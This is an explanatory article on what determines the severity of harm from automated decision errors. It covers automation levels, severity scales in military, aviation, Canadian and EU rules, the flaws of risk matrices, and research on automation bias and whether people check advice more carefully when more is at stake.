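# What determines how severe the harm from an automated decision is

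## What makes one automated error worse than another?

An automated decision system either recommends a decision to a person or makes the decision and carries it out itself. Banks use these systems to approve loans, hospitals to flag dangerous prescriptions, airlines to fly aircraft, and governments to sort applications for benefits. All of these systems are sometimes wrong. The resulting harm varies widely, and much of that variation has little to do with how wrong the system was.

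Suppose an ambulance service's routing program has an out-of-date map and proposes a road that ends at a closed bridge. A dispatcher sees the proposal an hour before a routine patient transfer. The screen lists two other routes, and the dispatcher could find out whether the bridge is open with one phone call. If the dispatcher misses the mistake anyway, the patient is late for an appointment. But suppose a crew gets the same proposal one minute before the turn-off, with a patient who is bleeding heavily. They see only one route and have no time to phone anybody, and if they take the road, the patient may die.

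The program made the same error both times, but the two scenes differ in consequence, options and time. Consequence covers how large the loss from a wrong decision is, how many people bear it, how long it lasts and whether anyone can undo it. Options are the alternatives a person must weigh within one decision. The crew had less to read than the dispatcher but also nothing to compare the bad route with, so a longer list could help or hurt. A dispatcher who has to check forty routes an hour has a separate problem, review load, which is the number of decisions or alerts one person must check in a given time. The time that matters is the intervention window, which runs from the first sign of an error to the last moment when someone can prevent its harm.

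### Harm, severity and risk

Engineers have mostly thought about harm from machinery. MIL-STD-882E, the US Defense Department's standard for system safety, counts death or injury, environmental impact and monetary loss, according to AcqNotes' *Risk & Safety Management*, a reference page on defence procurement. When an office wrongly refuses a permit, the harm doesn't fit these categories well. Losing a right, interest or privilege is also harm, and the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* deals with decisions that directly affect these.

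Severity is how bad the harm is if it occurs, regardless of how likely it is. Risk is the cost of an error multiplied by its probability. An error that costs $100 and occurs once in 10 decisions carries a risk of $10 per decision. An error that costs $100,000 and occurs once in 10,000 decisions carries the same risk but is a thousand times as severe. Under the military standard, engineers assign each hazard a severity category and a probability level instead of multiplying, then use a table to convert the pair into a risk level of high, serious, medium or low, according to conference slides from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA, 2014).

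Equal risks can need different treatment, because people get almost no practice at catching an error that occurs once in 10,000 decisions.

### From advice to action

A wrong recommendation does harm only if a person follows it, whereas a wrong action does harm unless a person intervenes. The Canadian directive applies to systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it, and it covers a system that only produces a score or summary for an officer to see while deciding. That seems sensible, since an officer who has seen a score is no longer deciding from scratch.

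A system's level of automation is how much of a decision the machine takes over, from pure advice to pure action, with many levels in between. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a scale of these levels in 1978, and later writers usually cite the version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
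|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Choosing among all of them |
| 3 | Narrows the selection to a few | Choosing among those few |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | Taking it or finding another |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approving or refusing |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Vetoing before the time runs out |
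| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Reversing the action, where possible |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Asking, then reversing |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Reversing whatever the computer reports |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing |

Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ only in whether the system offers all the options, a few or one. Only level 6 includes a time limit. Levels 7 to 9 differ in what the person learns afterwards, which helps only if someone can still undo the damage. The scale does not account for the consequences of a decision, so a film recommendation and a recommended drug dose can both be at level 4.

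The step from level 5 to level 6 is a large one because it reverses what happens when the person does nothing. If a busy dispatcher never answers, the ambulance stays parked at level 5 but drives to the closed bridge at level 6. Smart Information Flow Technologies, a research company, interprets the whole scale as a measure of the machine's authority to act without prior approval.

At lower levels of automation, where the system narrows the options a person chooses from, a short list is quicker to check than a long one but may leave out the right answer. The FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of the US aviation regulator's 2003 design standard, warns about cases where the automated options do not fit the situation and the user can choose nothing else. It recommends that users be able to override the automation, except when they have too little time to decide.

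Designers still use the scale. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied it to 36 papers on software in which a person and a program share the work of exploring data. Only five of the ten levels appeared, and in 20 of the papers the program offered a few options rather than the full set. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has four levels, running from AI that informs a human decision to AI that acts alone even when something unexpected happens. It classifies an automated lending system as supervised if humans can override its decisions afterwards, and puts the same system in the top category if they can't. The classification therefore depends partly on reversibility, which is part of consequence.

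Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the scale's single line from human control to computer control makes people think they must give up one to get the other, whereas a good design can offer a lot of both, as with surgical robots that let surgeons cut more precisely. He also cites a 2012 report in which the US Defense Science Board called the levels "unproductive" for planning development, and Sheridan's own surprise at how seriously people had taken them. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex systems, agree with an earlier critic that models of this kind may not describe what such operators really do. These objections count against using the scale to predict performance, but much less against using it to describe who has to approve what and how long they have to do it.

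### Where in the decision the error sits

Parasuraman and colleagues added a second dimension by dividing a decision into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, and the model was meant to help them decide which to automate and how far. In the ambulance case, road sensors and map updates supply the information, the program uses it to estimate travel times, one route goes to the top of the list, and a person or a machine sends that route to the vehicle.

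The stage at which an error occurs affects how easily a person can catch it. If the program has a correct map but ranks the routes badly, a dispatcher can see the better route further down the list. If the map is wrong, every travel time on the screen depends on it, so comparing the routes may reveal nothing, and the dispatcher needs information from outside the system. The FAA chapter has a similar example from air traffic control, in which a program predicts conflicts between aircraft using data from two kinds of radar. A false prediction can come from either radar or from the algorithm that combines their data, and the controller sees the same wrong output in all three cases.

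### From error to harm

A wrong output from an automated system causes harm unless a person notices the error, works out what is wrong, and corrects it in time. The catch probability is the chance that someone does all of this.

Options and review load mainly affect whether anyone notices the error, and time affects whether the correction arrives early enough. Consequence determines the size of the final loss. It might also affect whether anyone notices, if people check more carefully when they know a lot is at stake, but only experiments can settle that.

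A person can correct an error in time only if the intervention window is longer than the required time, which is the time they need to notice, diagnose, decide and act, plus the time the correction takes to work. The FAA chapter similarly divides fault handling into detection, diagnosis, prognosis and compensation. Prognosis, working out what will happen next, is easy to forget. For example, an ambulance crew that has spotted the error still has to judge whether turning round now is quicker than looking for another crossing ahead.

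The last part of the required time, the wait for the system to respond, can be the longest. In a power station or chemical plant, many minutes or even hours can pass between an operator's action and most of the plant's response, according to a chapter on supervisory control from the National Academies Press. A slow process gives people more time to think, but some of that time is needed for their action to take effect.

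The window opens at the first sign of an error, which may come long after the error itself. The ambulance service's map could have been wrong for months before any sign appeared. A silent failure, an automation error that triggers no alarm, is so dangerous because the window may be short by the time anyone sees a sign. The FAA chapter requires designers to make failures unambiguously obvious to the user, and it uses "silent" more broadly, for any automation that gives poor feedback about what it is doing.

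### Why people miss errors

People can fail to stop even a visible error because of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to assume all is well when there is no warning, without adequate checking. A dispatcher commits an error of commission by sending an ambulance to a bridge because the program recommended it, despite hearing on the radio that the bridge is closed. If the program gives no warning about a flooded road and the dispatcher therefore never looks into it, that is an error of omission. Extra information on the screen may help prevent the first kind of error but not the second, since a dispatcher who gets no warning sees no reason to look.

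Complacency is reduced monitoring of automation that is usually right. It overlaps with automation bias, which is about what someone does with a particular piece of advice rather than how closely they watch. Complacency is not clearly irrational, because if a routing program is right 999 times in 1,000, a dispatcher who checks every route will find nothing wrong with 999 of them.

The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill in people who only monitor automation, which makes it harder for them to take over. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley apply the term "out-of-the-loop" both to an operator deciding whether a plant needs intervention and to someone who merely accepts or rejects a computer's actions, so an official who clicks "approve" all day could qualify. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, a paper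 on air traffic management, points out that a person taking over has to understand both the situation and what the automation was doing about it, which may take longer than handling the situation without automation from the start.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of how automation creates this problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about chemical plants, power stations and similar processes, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate everything possible, leaving the operator to monitor the automation and do the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Operators therefore still have to make the rare, hard interventions, but they lose the routine work that used to prepare them.

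Lack of practice makes operators worse at taking control in several ways. Their manual skills decay, especially their feel for when and how hard to move a control. Experienced operators can shift a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing around the target. An expert who has only watched for a long time may have become inexperienced again. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Finally, someone who was not controlling the process has no current picture of its state. Bainbridge observed that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build up that picture. An operator called in by an alarm has to act without it, when something has probably gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

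Bainbridge drew on vigilance research to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Automation can also mask a developing fault by compensating for it, so that the trend becomes visible only once it is beyond control and too late for the operator to intervene.

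She argues that if a computer makes the decisions because it is faster than a person and weighs more factors, no person can verify those decisions as they happen. Someone monitoring the computer can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and it is unclear on what basis they could do so if the computer was installed because human judgement was not good enough.

She supported these arguments with other people's studies and ran no experiment of her own in the paper. The half-hour limit, for instance, comes from work on watching for rare signals, so it does not transfer directly to an official reading one case file after another. The general pattern has lasted, though. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at case studies from three domains and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. *The ironies of human factors* (2025)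 extends the idea, arguing that designers treat the variability of human behaviour as a liability, even though their procedures, training and automation would rarely work without people who adapt.

Bainbridge thought the remedy for a failure depended on time and cost. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If the process can run for several minutes while an operator works out what is happening, the operator can handle the failure. When failures unfold somewhat faster, operators can only use responses they have practiced on a realistic simulator, so the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the most spending on operator training. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she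 thought they should not build the process.

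## How is the consequence of a wrong decision measured?

Safety engineers measure a consequence by sorting it into one of a few categories, each with a written threshold. Governments have borrowed this method for decisions about people, although people's losses are harder to fit to thresholds.

### Categories for weapons and aircraft

*MIL-STD-882E*, a US military standard, has four severity categories. A hazard belongs in a category if it could cause any one of the losses listed under it.

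| Category | Injury or illness | Environmental damage | Money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant, irreversible | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or harm that may put at least three people in hospital | Significant, reversible | $1 million to just under $10 million |
| Marginal | At least one lost work day | Moderate, reversible | $100,000 to just under $1 million |
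| Negligible | No lost work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

These thresholds come from the 2012 edition. The active version is *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). The top category has no upper limit, so an accident that kills one person is placed in the same category as one that kills three hundred.

European rules for large aircraft grade a failure by its effect on the aircraft, the crew and the passengers, and set a maximum probability for each severity class.

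| Class | Typical effect | Average probability allowed per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Can exceed 1 in 100,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possible injuries | At most 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to work reliably, or death or serious injury for a few occupants | At most 1 in 10 million |
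| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | At most 1 in 1 billion |

The limit for catastrophic failures comes from a rough calculation. Regulators started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the resulting rate of one per 10 million flight hours equally among them. According to Sofema Aviation (2024), a training company, designers must also assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however low its probability of failure.

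The classes have become finer over time. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) required major failures to be "improbable" and catastrophic ones "extremely improbable", and the European *AMJ 25.1309* also has a hazardous class between the two.

The aircraft rules use the severity grade to set how reliable a system must be, so assigning the grade is itself a safety decision. The grade also depends on what engineers expect of the crew, because a failure that pilots can handle easily counts as less severe. The car-safety standard ISO 26262 grades the driver's ability to control the situation separately, which at least makes the assumption about the driver explicit.

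### From machinery to people

Before using an automated decision system, Canadian federal departments have to grade it with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. In the May 2026 version, the risk questions carry up to 169 points, and the percentage of those points a system receives determines its level.

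| Level | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | 0% to 25% |
| II | Moderate | 26% to 50% |
| III | High | 51% to 75% |
| IV | Very high | 76% to 100% |

Higher levels bring stricter requirements, including more human involvement in the decision.

The impact questions cover rights, equality, privacy, health, economic interests and the environment, as well as how long a decision's effects last and whether they are reversible. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* described typical Level I effects as "reversible and brief" and typical Level IV effects as "irreversible and perpetual". The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed moving these properties into the definition of each level. The government amended the directive in June 2025 and, according to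 its *Progress on AI in government* page, added more detailed impact questions to the tool.

The final score measures much more than the consequences of a wrong decision. The 20 impact questions carry only 52 of the 169 points, fewer than the 55 for questions about data. A system with the worst possible answer to every impact question and no points elsewhere would score 31 percent, which is Level II, or "moderate impact". A system with no impact points could score 69 percent and reach Level III. Real assessments are unlikely to be this lopsided, since a system that can cause severe harm will usually score on other questions too. Still, a department can't tell from the level alone how bad a wrong decision would be.

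Precautions can also lower the score. If a department earns at least 80 percent of the points for mitigation, the tool deducts 15 percent from the system's raw impact score. A raw score of 90 points, or 53 percent, then falls to 76.5 points, or 45 percent, and the system moves from Level III to Level II. Precautions may well make an error less likely, but not necessarily less severe. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) criticises this combination of impact and mitigation as unclear. It also criticises the lack of a stated reason for giving some questions a wider range of scores than others.

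The least defensible rule requires officials who don't know the answer to a question to select the option with the lowest score. A department that has never studied how long its errors last therefore gets a better score than one that has found they last for years. The form also collects little context that might reveal the problem. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) found that only nine of the 65 risk questions in the assessment of Canada's system for sorting visa applications asked for a long written explanation.

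The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has no score. Article 7(2) lists criteria that the European Commission must consider before it adds a use of AI to the Act's list of high-risk systems, which have to meet stricter requirements. The European Parliament and Council (2026) have since amended the Act. In the 2024 wording, the criteria are:

- (a) the system's purpose
- (b) how widely people use it or are likely to
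- (c) the kind and amount of data it processes
- (d) how autonomously it acts, and whether a person can override it
- (e) any harm it has already caused, or serious concern about such harm
- (f) how intense the harm could be, and whether it could affect many people or fall mainly on one group
- (g) how much people depend on the outcome, especially if they can't opt out
- (h) imbalances of power, and the vulnerability of those affected
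- (i) how easily anyone can correct or reverse the outcome
- (j) the size and likelihood of the benefits
- (k) what redress and protection existing EU law provides

The list doesn't specify how much each criterion counts, so two officials could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it belongs on the list.

### What the scales count

All four scales cover the size of a loss, but they differ on almost everything else.

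| | Number of people | Duration | Reversibility | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military standard | Only for hospital cases | Permanent disability, lost work days | Only for the environment | No |
| Aircraft classes | A few deaths or many | No | No | No |
| Canadian assessment | Individuals or communities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Article 7(2) | Yes | Not named | Yes | Yes |

Reversibility matters more for decisions about people than for crashes, because an office can usually change a decision later. But reversing the decision may not reverse the harm. If an agency wrongly stops a family's housing benefit and pays the full amount three months later, the family may have already lost its home. The same error might have been fully reversible in the first week. An assessor therefore needs to know whether the rules permit a correction and how soon one is likely.

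Under the EU criterion, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, officials may not treat an outcome as easily reversible if it harms health, safety or fundamental rights. An agency therefore cannot cite its appeals process to call a wrongful refusal harmless. But a brief, fully corrected safety problem also counts as hard to reverse.

The size of the loss also depends on how vulnerable the person is. A $200 fine that only annoys one person can leave another without enough food for a month. Under the military standard, both cases count as a $200 loss.

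None of the scales has a separate measure for how the harm from a false positive differs from the harm from a false negative. A false positive occurs when the system acts or raises a flag but shouldn't, and a false negative occurs when it should but doesn't. In a system that detects ineligible benefit claims, a false positive stops a payment to someone entitled to it, and a false negative lets an improper payment continue. Aircraft engineers can account for the difference by grading each failure separately, so that a false fire warning and an undetected fire get different classes. The Canadian tool, however, produces one level for the whole system.

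The difference determines how sure a system should be before it acts. Let *p* be the probability that a claimant is ineligible, *S* the cost of wrongly stopping a payment and *W* the cost of wrongly continuing it. Stopping the payment has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*S*, and continuing it has an expected cost of *pW*. Stopping is therefore the cheaper choice only if

*p* > *S* / (*S* + *W*).

If a wrongful stop causes $9,000 in total harm and a wrongful payment causes $1,000, the agency should be more than 90 percent sure that a payment is wrongful before stopping it. That threshold depends heavily on whose losses the agency includes. If it includes only its own money, the harm it counts from a wrongful stop is close to zero, and even a slight suspicion seems to justify stopping the payment.

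### A credit limit, a benefit and an engine

Suppose a bank's system wrongly cuts a customer's credit limit from $8,000 to $2,000, and the bank restores it two weeks later. Under the military standard this is negligible, because the customer may not have lost any money. The Canadian directive doesn't apply to banks, but in its wording the error is probably closest to Level II, which is for moderate, short-term effects that are likely reversible. Article 7(2) is about types of system, so it doesn't grade individual errors. The Act already treats systems that assess creditworthiness as high-risk, and the introduction to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* notes that organisations must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use one. Their duties are the same however much a typical error harms customers.

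Suppose a government system wrongly stops a benefit of $1,000 a month for three months. The military grade is again negligible, since $3,000 is far below $100,000. That grade doesn't help here, because it puts the benefit and the credit limit in the same category even if the claimant ends up homeless. The Canadian wording separates them by placing effects that are high, hard to reverse and possibly ongoing at Level III. The EU criteria fit best, because the claimant depends on the payment, can't choose another agency and may be poor or ill.

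A benefit system can still get a low Canadian grade. The Government of Canada published an assessment, apparently of a machine-learning system for handling employment-insurance work, that lists no requirements for staff training or special approval. Under the 2023 directive, only Level I systems needed no training, which suggests this system was graded Level I. A low level may be reasonable if a system only sorts files for officials, but it describes the system's role in the process rather than how serious it is to lose the benefit.

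Aviation's severity categories suit an unneeded engine shutdown better than the Canadian or EU measures do. If automation shuts down one of two healthy engines in cruise, the crew has more work and less margin for another failure, so the error would probably be classed as major. If the other engine has already failed, the same shutdown could be catastrophic. Aircraft engineers can grade the two situations separately. The Canadian levels don't account for altitude or the state of the other engine, and they are meant for administrative decisions. The EU's reversibility rule also fits poorly, because pilots may be able to restart the engine within minutes, which could make even a dangerous shutdown count as reversible. The EU AI Act leaves most regulation of aircraft to aviation law.

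### Can a table rank risks?

Engineers combine severity with probability in a table called a risk matrix. Tony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) showed that such a table can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

A simple risk matrix might have two levels of probability, divided at 50 percent, and two levels of loss, divided at $500. An error that is low on both counts is a low risk, and an error that is high on one is a medium risk. Error A has a 35 percent chance of costing $400, so its expected loss is $140, and it is a low risk because it is low on both counts. Error B has a 15 percent chance of costing $600, so its expected loss is $90, but it is a medium risk because $600 is above the dividing line. An organisation that fixes medium risks first will fix B before A, even though A has the larger expected loss.

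A risk matrix is most likely to rate a smaller risk above a larger one when severe errors are rare and mild ones are common, which is how many automated systems are supposed to work. Cox constructed a case in which every risk rated medium is smaller than every risk rated low, so a coin toss would rank them better. He also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, partly because it gives very different risks the same rating.

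The military standard's matrix has the same problem. Its appendix suggests defining "remote" as a probability between one in a million and one in a thousand over an item's life, and "occasional" as one between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. A $10 million loss with a probability of two in a million is catastrophic and remote, so the matrix rates it a serious risk, although the expected loss is $20. A $900,000 loss with a probability of nine in a thousand is marginal and occasional, so it rates only as a medium risk, although the expected loss is $8,100, about 400 times as much.

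Defenders of risk matrices reply that this criticism expects too much of the tool. Julian Talbot, a risk consultant, argued in *What's Right with Risk Matrices?* that matrices remain a practical way to compare and discuss risks despite their limits. Engineers often have no reliable probability to multiply, especially for a new system, and using a rough category can be more honest than inventing a number. They may also want to give a catastrophe more weight than its expected loss. That is a good reason to rank a possible death above a frequent scratch, but it is less convincing for ranking an expected loss of $20 above one of $8,100 when both are only money.

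Better matrix design removes some of the errors. One of Cox's conditions for a sound matrix is that every risk in the top category must be larger than every risk in the bottom one. The military matrix meets this condition for financial losses. With the suggested probabilities, the smallest high risk has an expected loss of $10,000, and the largest low risk stays below $1,000. The confusion is in the categories between them. Levine, in *Improving Risk Matrices* (2012), recommended logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the probability or loss by a fixed factor, because category boundaries can then follow lines of equal risk more closely. Wide categories still hide large differences, though. Probabilities within the "remote" category vary by a factor of a thousand.

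A matrix therefore seems reasonable for separating urgent hazards from trivial ones, but it is a bad way to choose between two hazards in the middle. Anyone who has the underlying numbers should use them instead.

### Small losses to many people

Suppose a faulty rule in a benefits system underpays 50,000 people by $40 a month. Over a year, each person loses $480, and together they lose $24 million. An assessor who grades each wrong payment separately will call it negligible, and under the military standard a negligible loss can be at most a medium risk, even if it happens constantly. If the assessor instead grades the faulty rule as a single hazard, the loss is well above the $10 million threshold for a catastrophe.

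The second approach makes more sense for software, because a wrong rule produces the same mistake in every file it is applied to, while a clerk's arithmetic mistake usually affects only one. Engineers built the older scales around mishaps such as explosions or crashes, where it is obvious what counts as one event. With a faulty rule, the assessor has to decide what counts as one event, and that choice can move the grade from the bottom of the scale to the top.

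Errors that cause the same total financial loss can differ in severity. A bank that loses $24 million loses as much as the 50,000 claimants did together, but some of the claimants may have gone without heating. Injuries have no agreed total, because under the military standard no number of lost work days is equivalent to a death.

The Canadian tool takes some account of scale, as its instructions suggest more frequent reviews for systems that affect many clients. But a department doesn't multiply the harm to each client by the number of clients, so a system that makes 500 decisions a year and one that makes five million can get the same level. Article 7(2) takes more account of scale, because the Commission must consider both how widely people use a system and whether it could harm many people. The Commission would still have to judge how many $40 losses are as bad as one eviction.

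## Do people check automated advice more carefully when more is at stake?

A doctor might skim a program's advice on a sore throat but check its chemotherapy dose line by line. If people generally behave like this, they are most likely to catch the errors that could do the most damage, which partly limits the harm from high-stakes decisions.

There is a good argument for expecting this. Let *p* be the probability that the advice is wrong, *c* the chance that a check exposes the error, *L* the loss if nobody catches it and *k* the cost of checking. A check is worth making if

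*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*.

If the advice is wrong once in 1,000 times, and a check takes $5 worth of somebody's time and catches 80 percent of errors, checking pays only when an error would cost more than $6,250. A sensible person would therefore accept the advice on small decisions and check it carefully on large ones.

People have to check much more carefully to offset higher stakes, though. If they miss half of all $1,000 errors, each error costs $500 on average. To keep the average at $500 for $10,000 errors, they could miss only 5 percent.

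Higher stakes might make people less willing to rely on a system, make them put more effort into checking it, or make their checks more accurate. One of these effects can occur without the others. For example, a worried doctor may reread a dose four times and still not notice that the program used the wrong body weight.

### Following the aid with the answer on the screen

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999, and Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes it in detail. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator for eight trials of just over eight minutes each. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, reported when they passed points on a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone.

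Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 the aid didn't announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
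| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the 88 routine events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions. On average they guessed that it announced 81 percent of events, when the actual figure was 94 percent. They relied on the aid even though they underestimated it, so asking people how far they trust a system is a poor way to find out whether they check it. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors, although that correlation can't show which came first.

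The aid still improved the total score. It led to about 11 more correct responses on routine events and about six fewer on the other twelve, which is a net benefit if every event matters equally. If a mistake on one of those twelve events were twice as harmful as a mistake on a routine one, the students would have been better off without the aid.

The students took part for course credit, so they had almost nothing to lose. Their results show how people treat an automated aid when the stakes are low. An optimist would assume that people with more to lose would do better.

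### Pilots and a false fire warning

Professional pilots know how much harm a mistake in the air can do. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) studied pilots trained on computerised cockpits during simulated flights with opportunities for errors of omission and commission.

In one event, the alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), although the researchers had reminded them before the flights that five other indicators of a fire were available. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

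The pilots therefore knew the right rule and broke it. Whether higher stakes could help depends on why they broke it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes "weak" automation bias, in which a person never consults the evidence against the machine, from "strong" automation bias, in which the person knows about that evidence and follows the machine anyway. A pilot with more to lose might check more instruments, which would help with the weak kind. It would help less if the pilot had already seen normal readings and believed the computer over them. Extra checking may also not help when people look straight at a reading without taking it in.

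A fire warning is also a special case, because waiting is dangerous if the fire is real. The high stakes are a reason for the pilot to check the warning, but also to act at once.

### When researchers change the stakes

Three of Skitka's studies varied the risk directly, using written scenarios instead of a simulator. In each study, a computer and some gauges gave conflicting information, and students chose between them after reading how reliable each was.

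Seventy students imagined flying a plane with two engines. The computer reported a fire in one engine, and the gauges indicated that the other was failing. Shutting down the wrong engine would be much more dangerous if the nearest airport was far away, but the distance made no measurable difference to their choices. They followed whichever source was more reliable and showed no general preference for the computer.

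Another 69 students imagined driving home late at night. One source indicated that they should stop the car at once to save the engine, and the other indicated that nothing was wrong. In a safe neighbourhood they leaned towards stopping, even when the warning came from the less reliable source. In an unsafe neighbourhood, where stopping was itself risky, this preference disappeared.

The last 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor. One source called for an emergency shutdown, which could leave thousands of people without electricity for hours, and the other indicated no problem. The students tended to choose the shutdown, much more so if an overheating reactor could release radiation. This tendency did not depend on how reliable the source calling for the shutdown was.

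The stakes affected decisions in two of the three scenarios, but by changing which action people preferred rather than which source they trusted. People leaned towards the action they would regret least if it was wrong. That is often sensible, for the same reason that an agency should need less evidence to act when failing to act would do great harm. But it doesn't protect against false alarms about disasters, and people may even be more willing to act on a false warning when the threatened disaster is worse.

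The scenarios measured how willing students were to rely on automated advice. We can learn little from them about how much effort students would put into checking it, because Skitka showed them the conflicting evidence. Students who couldn't avoid seeing the gauge readings treated them fairly, so she concluded that people in the simulator had mostly failed to look at the gauges. That seems plausible, but the scenarios also removed the joystick, the clock and all the other tasks, which could also explain the difference.

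### Making people answer for their decisions

Researchers can also raise the stakes for the person doing the checking by holding them accountable for the result. Mosier and colleagues tried this with their pilots and found no significant effect on performance. Pilots who felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, did check more and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to both check their instruments and feel responsible for what happens.

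Skitka, Mosier and Burdick got a more encouraging result in an experiment published in 2000. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias. What people have to answer for probably matters a lot, since a clerk whose manager counts closed files has a good reason to check less.

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested a weaker form of accountability in hiring. Participants used a dashboard with AI recommendations to choose which job applicants would advance. Some read only general information about the system, some also learned that it could make errors, and some learned that they were responsible for the decision.

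Participants who knew about possible errors checked the recommendations more thoroughly. Reminding participants of their responsibility had no such effect, which surprised the researchers. Across the experiment, people who checked more also picked more suitable applicants. The group that knew about errors also rated its own decisions more highly, though these ratings don't measure how good the decisions were.

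In the formula, reminding people of their responsibility raises their personal share of *L*, the loss, while warning them about errors raises their estimate of *p*, the chance that the advice is wrong. Doubling either one has the same effect on whether a check is worthwhile, but people don't seem to treat them the same way. Perhaps someone who already takes the job seriously learns nothing from being told it is important, but starts looking for mistakes when told that the system makes them.

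### Do experts do better?

Experts usually have more at stake than students and more knowledge to check advice with. But Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions can't prevent it. They linked complacency to situations in which other tasks compete for a person's attention. Jovchevski and colleagues note that the review also lists two factors related to stakes, accountability and how critical an event seems, among those that influence automation bias.

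Later work fits the finding about experts. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2023 study of mammogram readings in which wrong recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, although the less experienced ones followed them more often. Mosier and colleagues, however, found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even in people who had only one task, such as reading a heart trace with a computer's interpretation beside it.

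In another simulator experiment in Skitka's report, students who had learned about automation bias, including the two kinds of error it causes, followed fewer wrong instructions. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and all of them had an aid that gave six wrong instructions. Those with ordinary training followed an average of 3.84, compared with 2.59 for those who had learned about the bias. Ordering students to verify every instruction didn't produce a significant improvement, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message or giving the student a partner. None of these measures, including the training, reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed.

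Training therefore reduced one kind of error by only about a third. That would offset a 50 percent rise in the harm from each error, but the harm from errors in real decisions varies by far more than that. A fatal drug error, for example, is many times worse than a wasted prescription.

Research on newer systems has found similar results. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies published between 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. It reports that people who put more effort into verification are less likely to go along with an AI's mistakes. Explanations from the AI can make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate, and explanations that are too technical or too simple can increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

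According to Romeo and Conti, people are also more likely to trust a system when they shouldn't if its recommendations are hard to verify. This could undo much of the benefit of high stakes, because some of the gravest decisions are also among the hardest to check. A bank officer can verify an applicant's income with one document, but a doctor who doubts a cancer diagnosis may need another scan, a biopsy or a second specialist, none of which is easier to get because the doctor is worried.

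### How real are the stakes in a laboratory?

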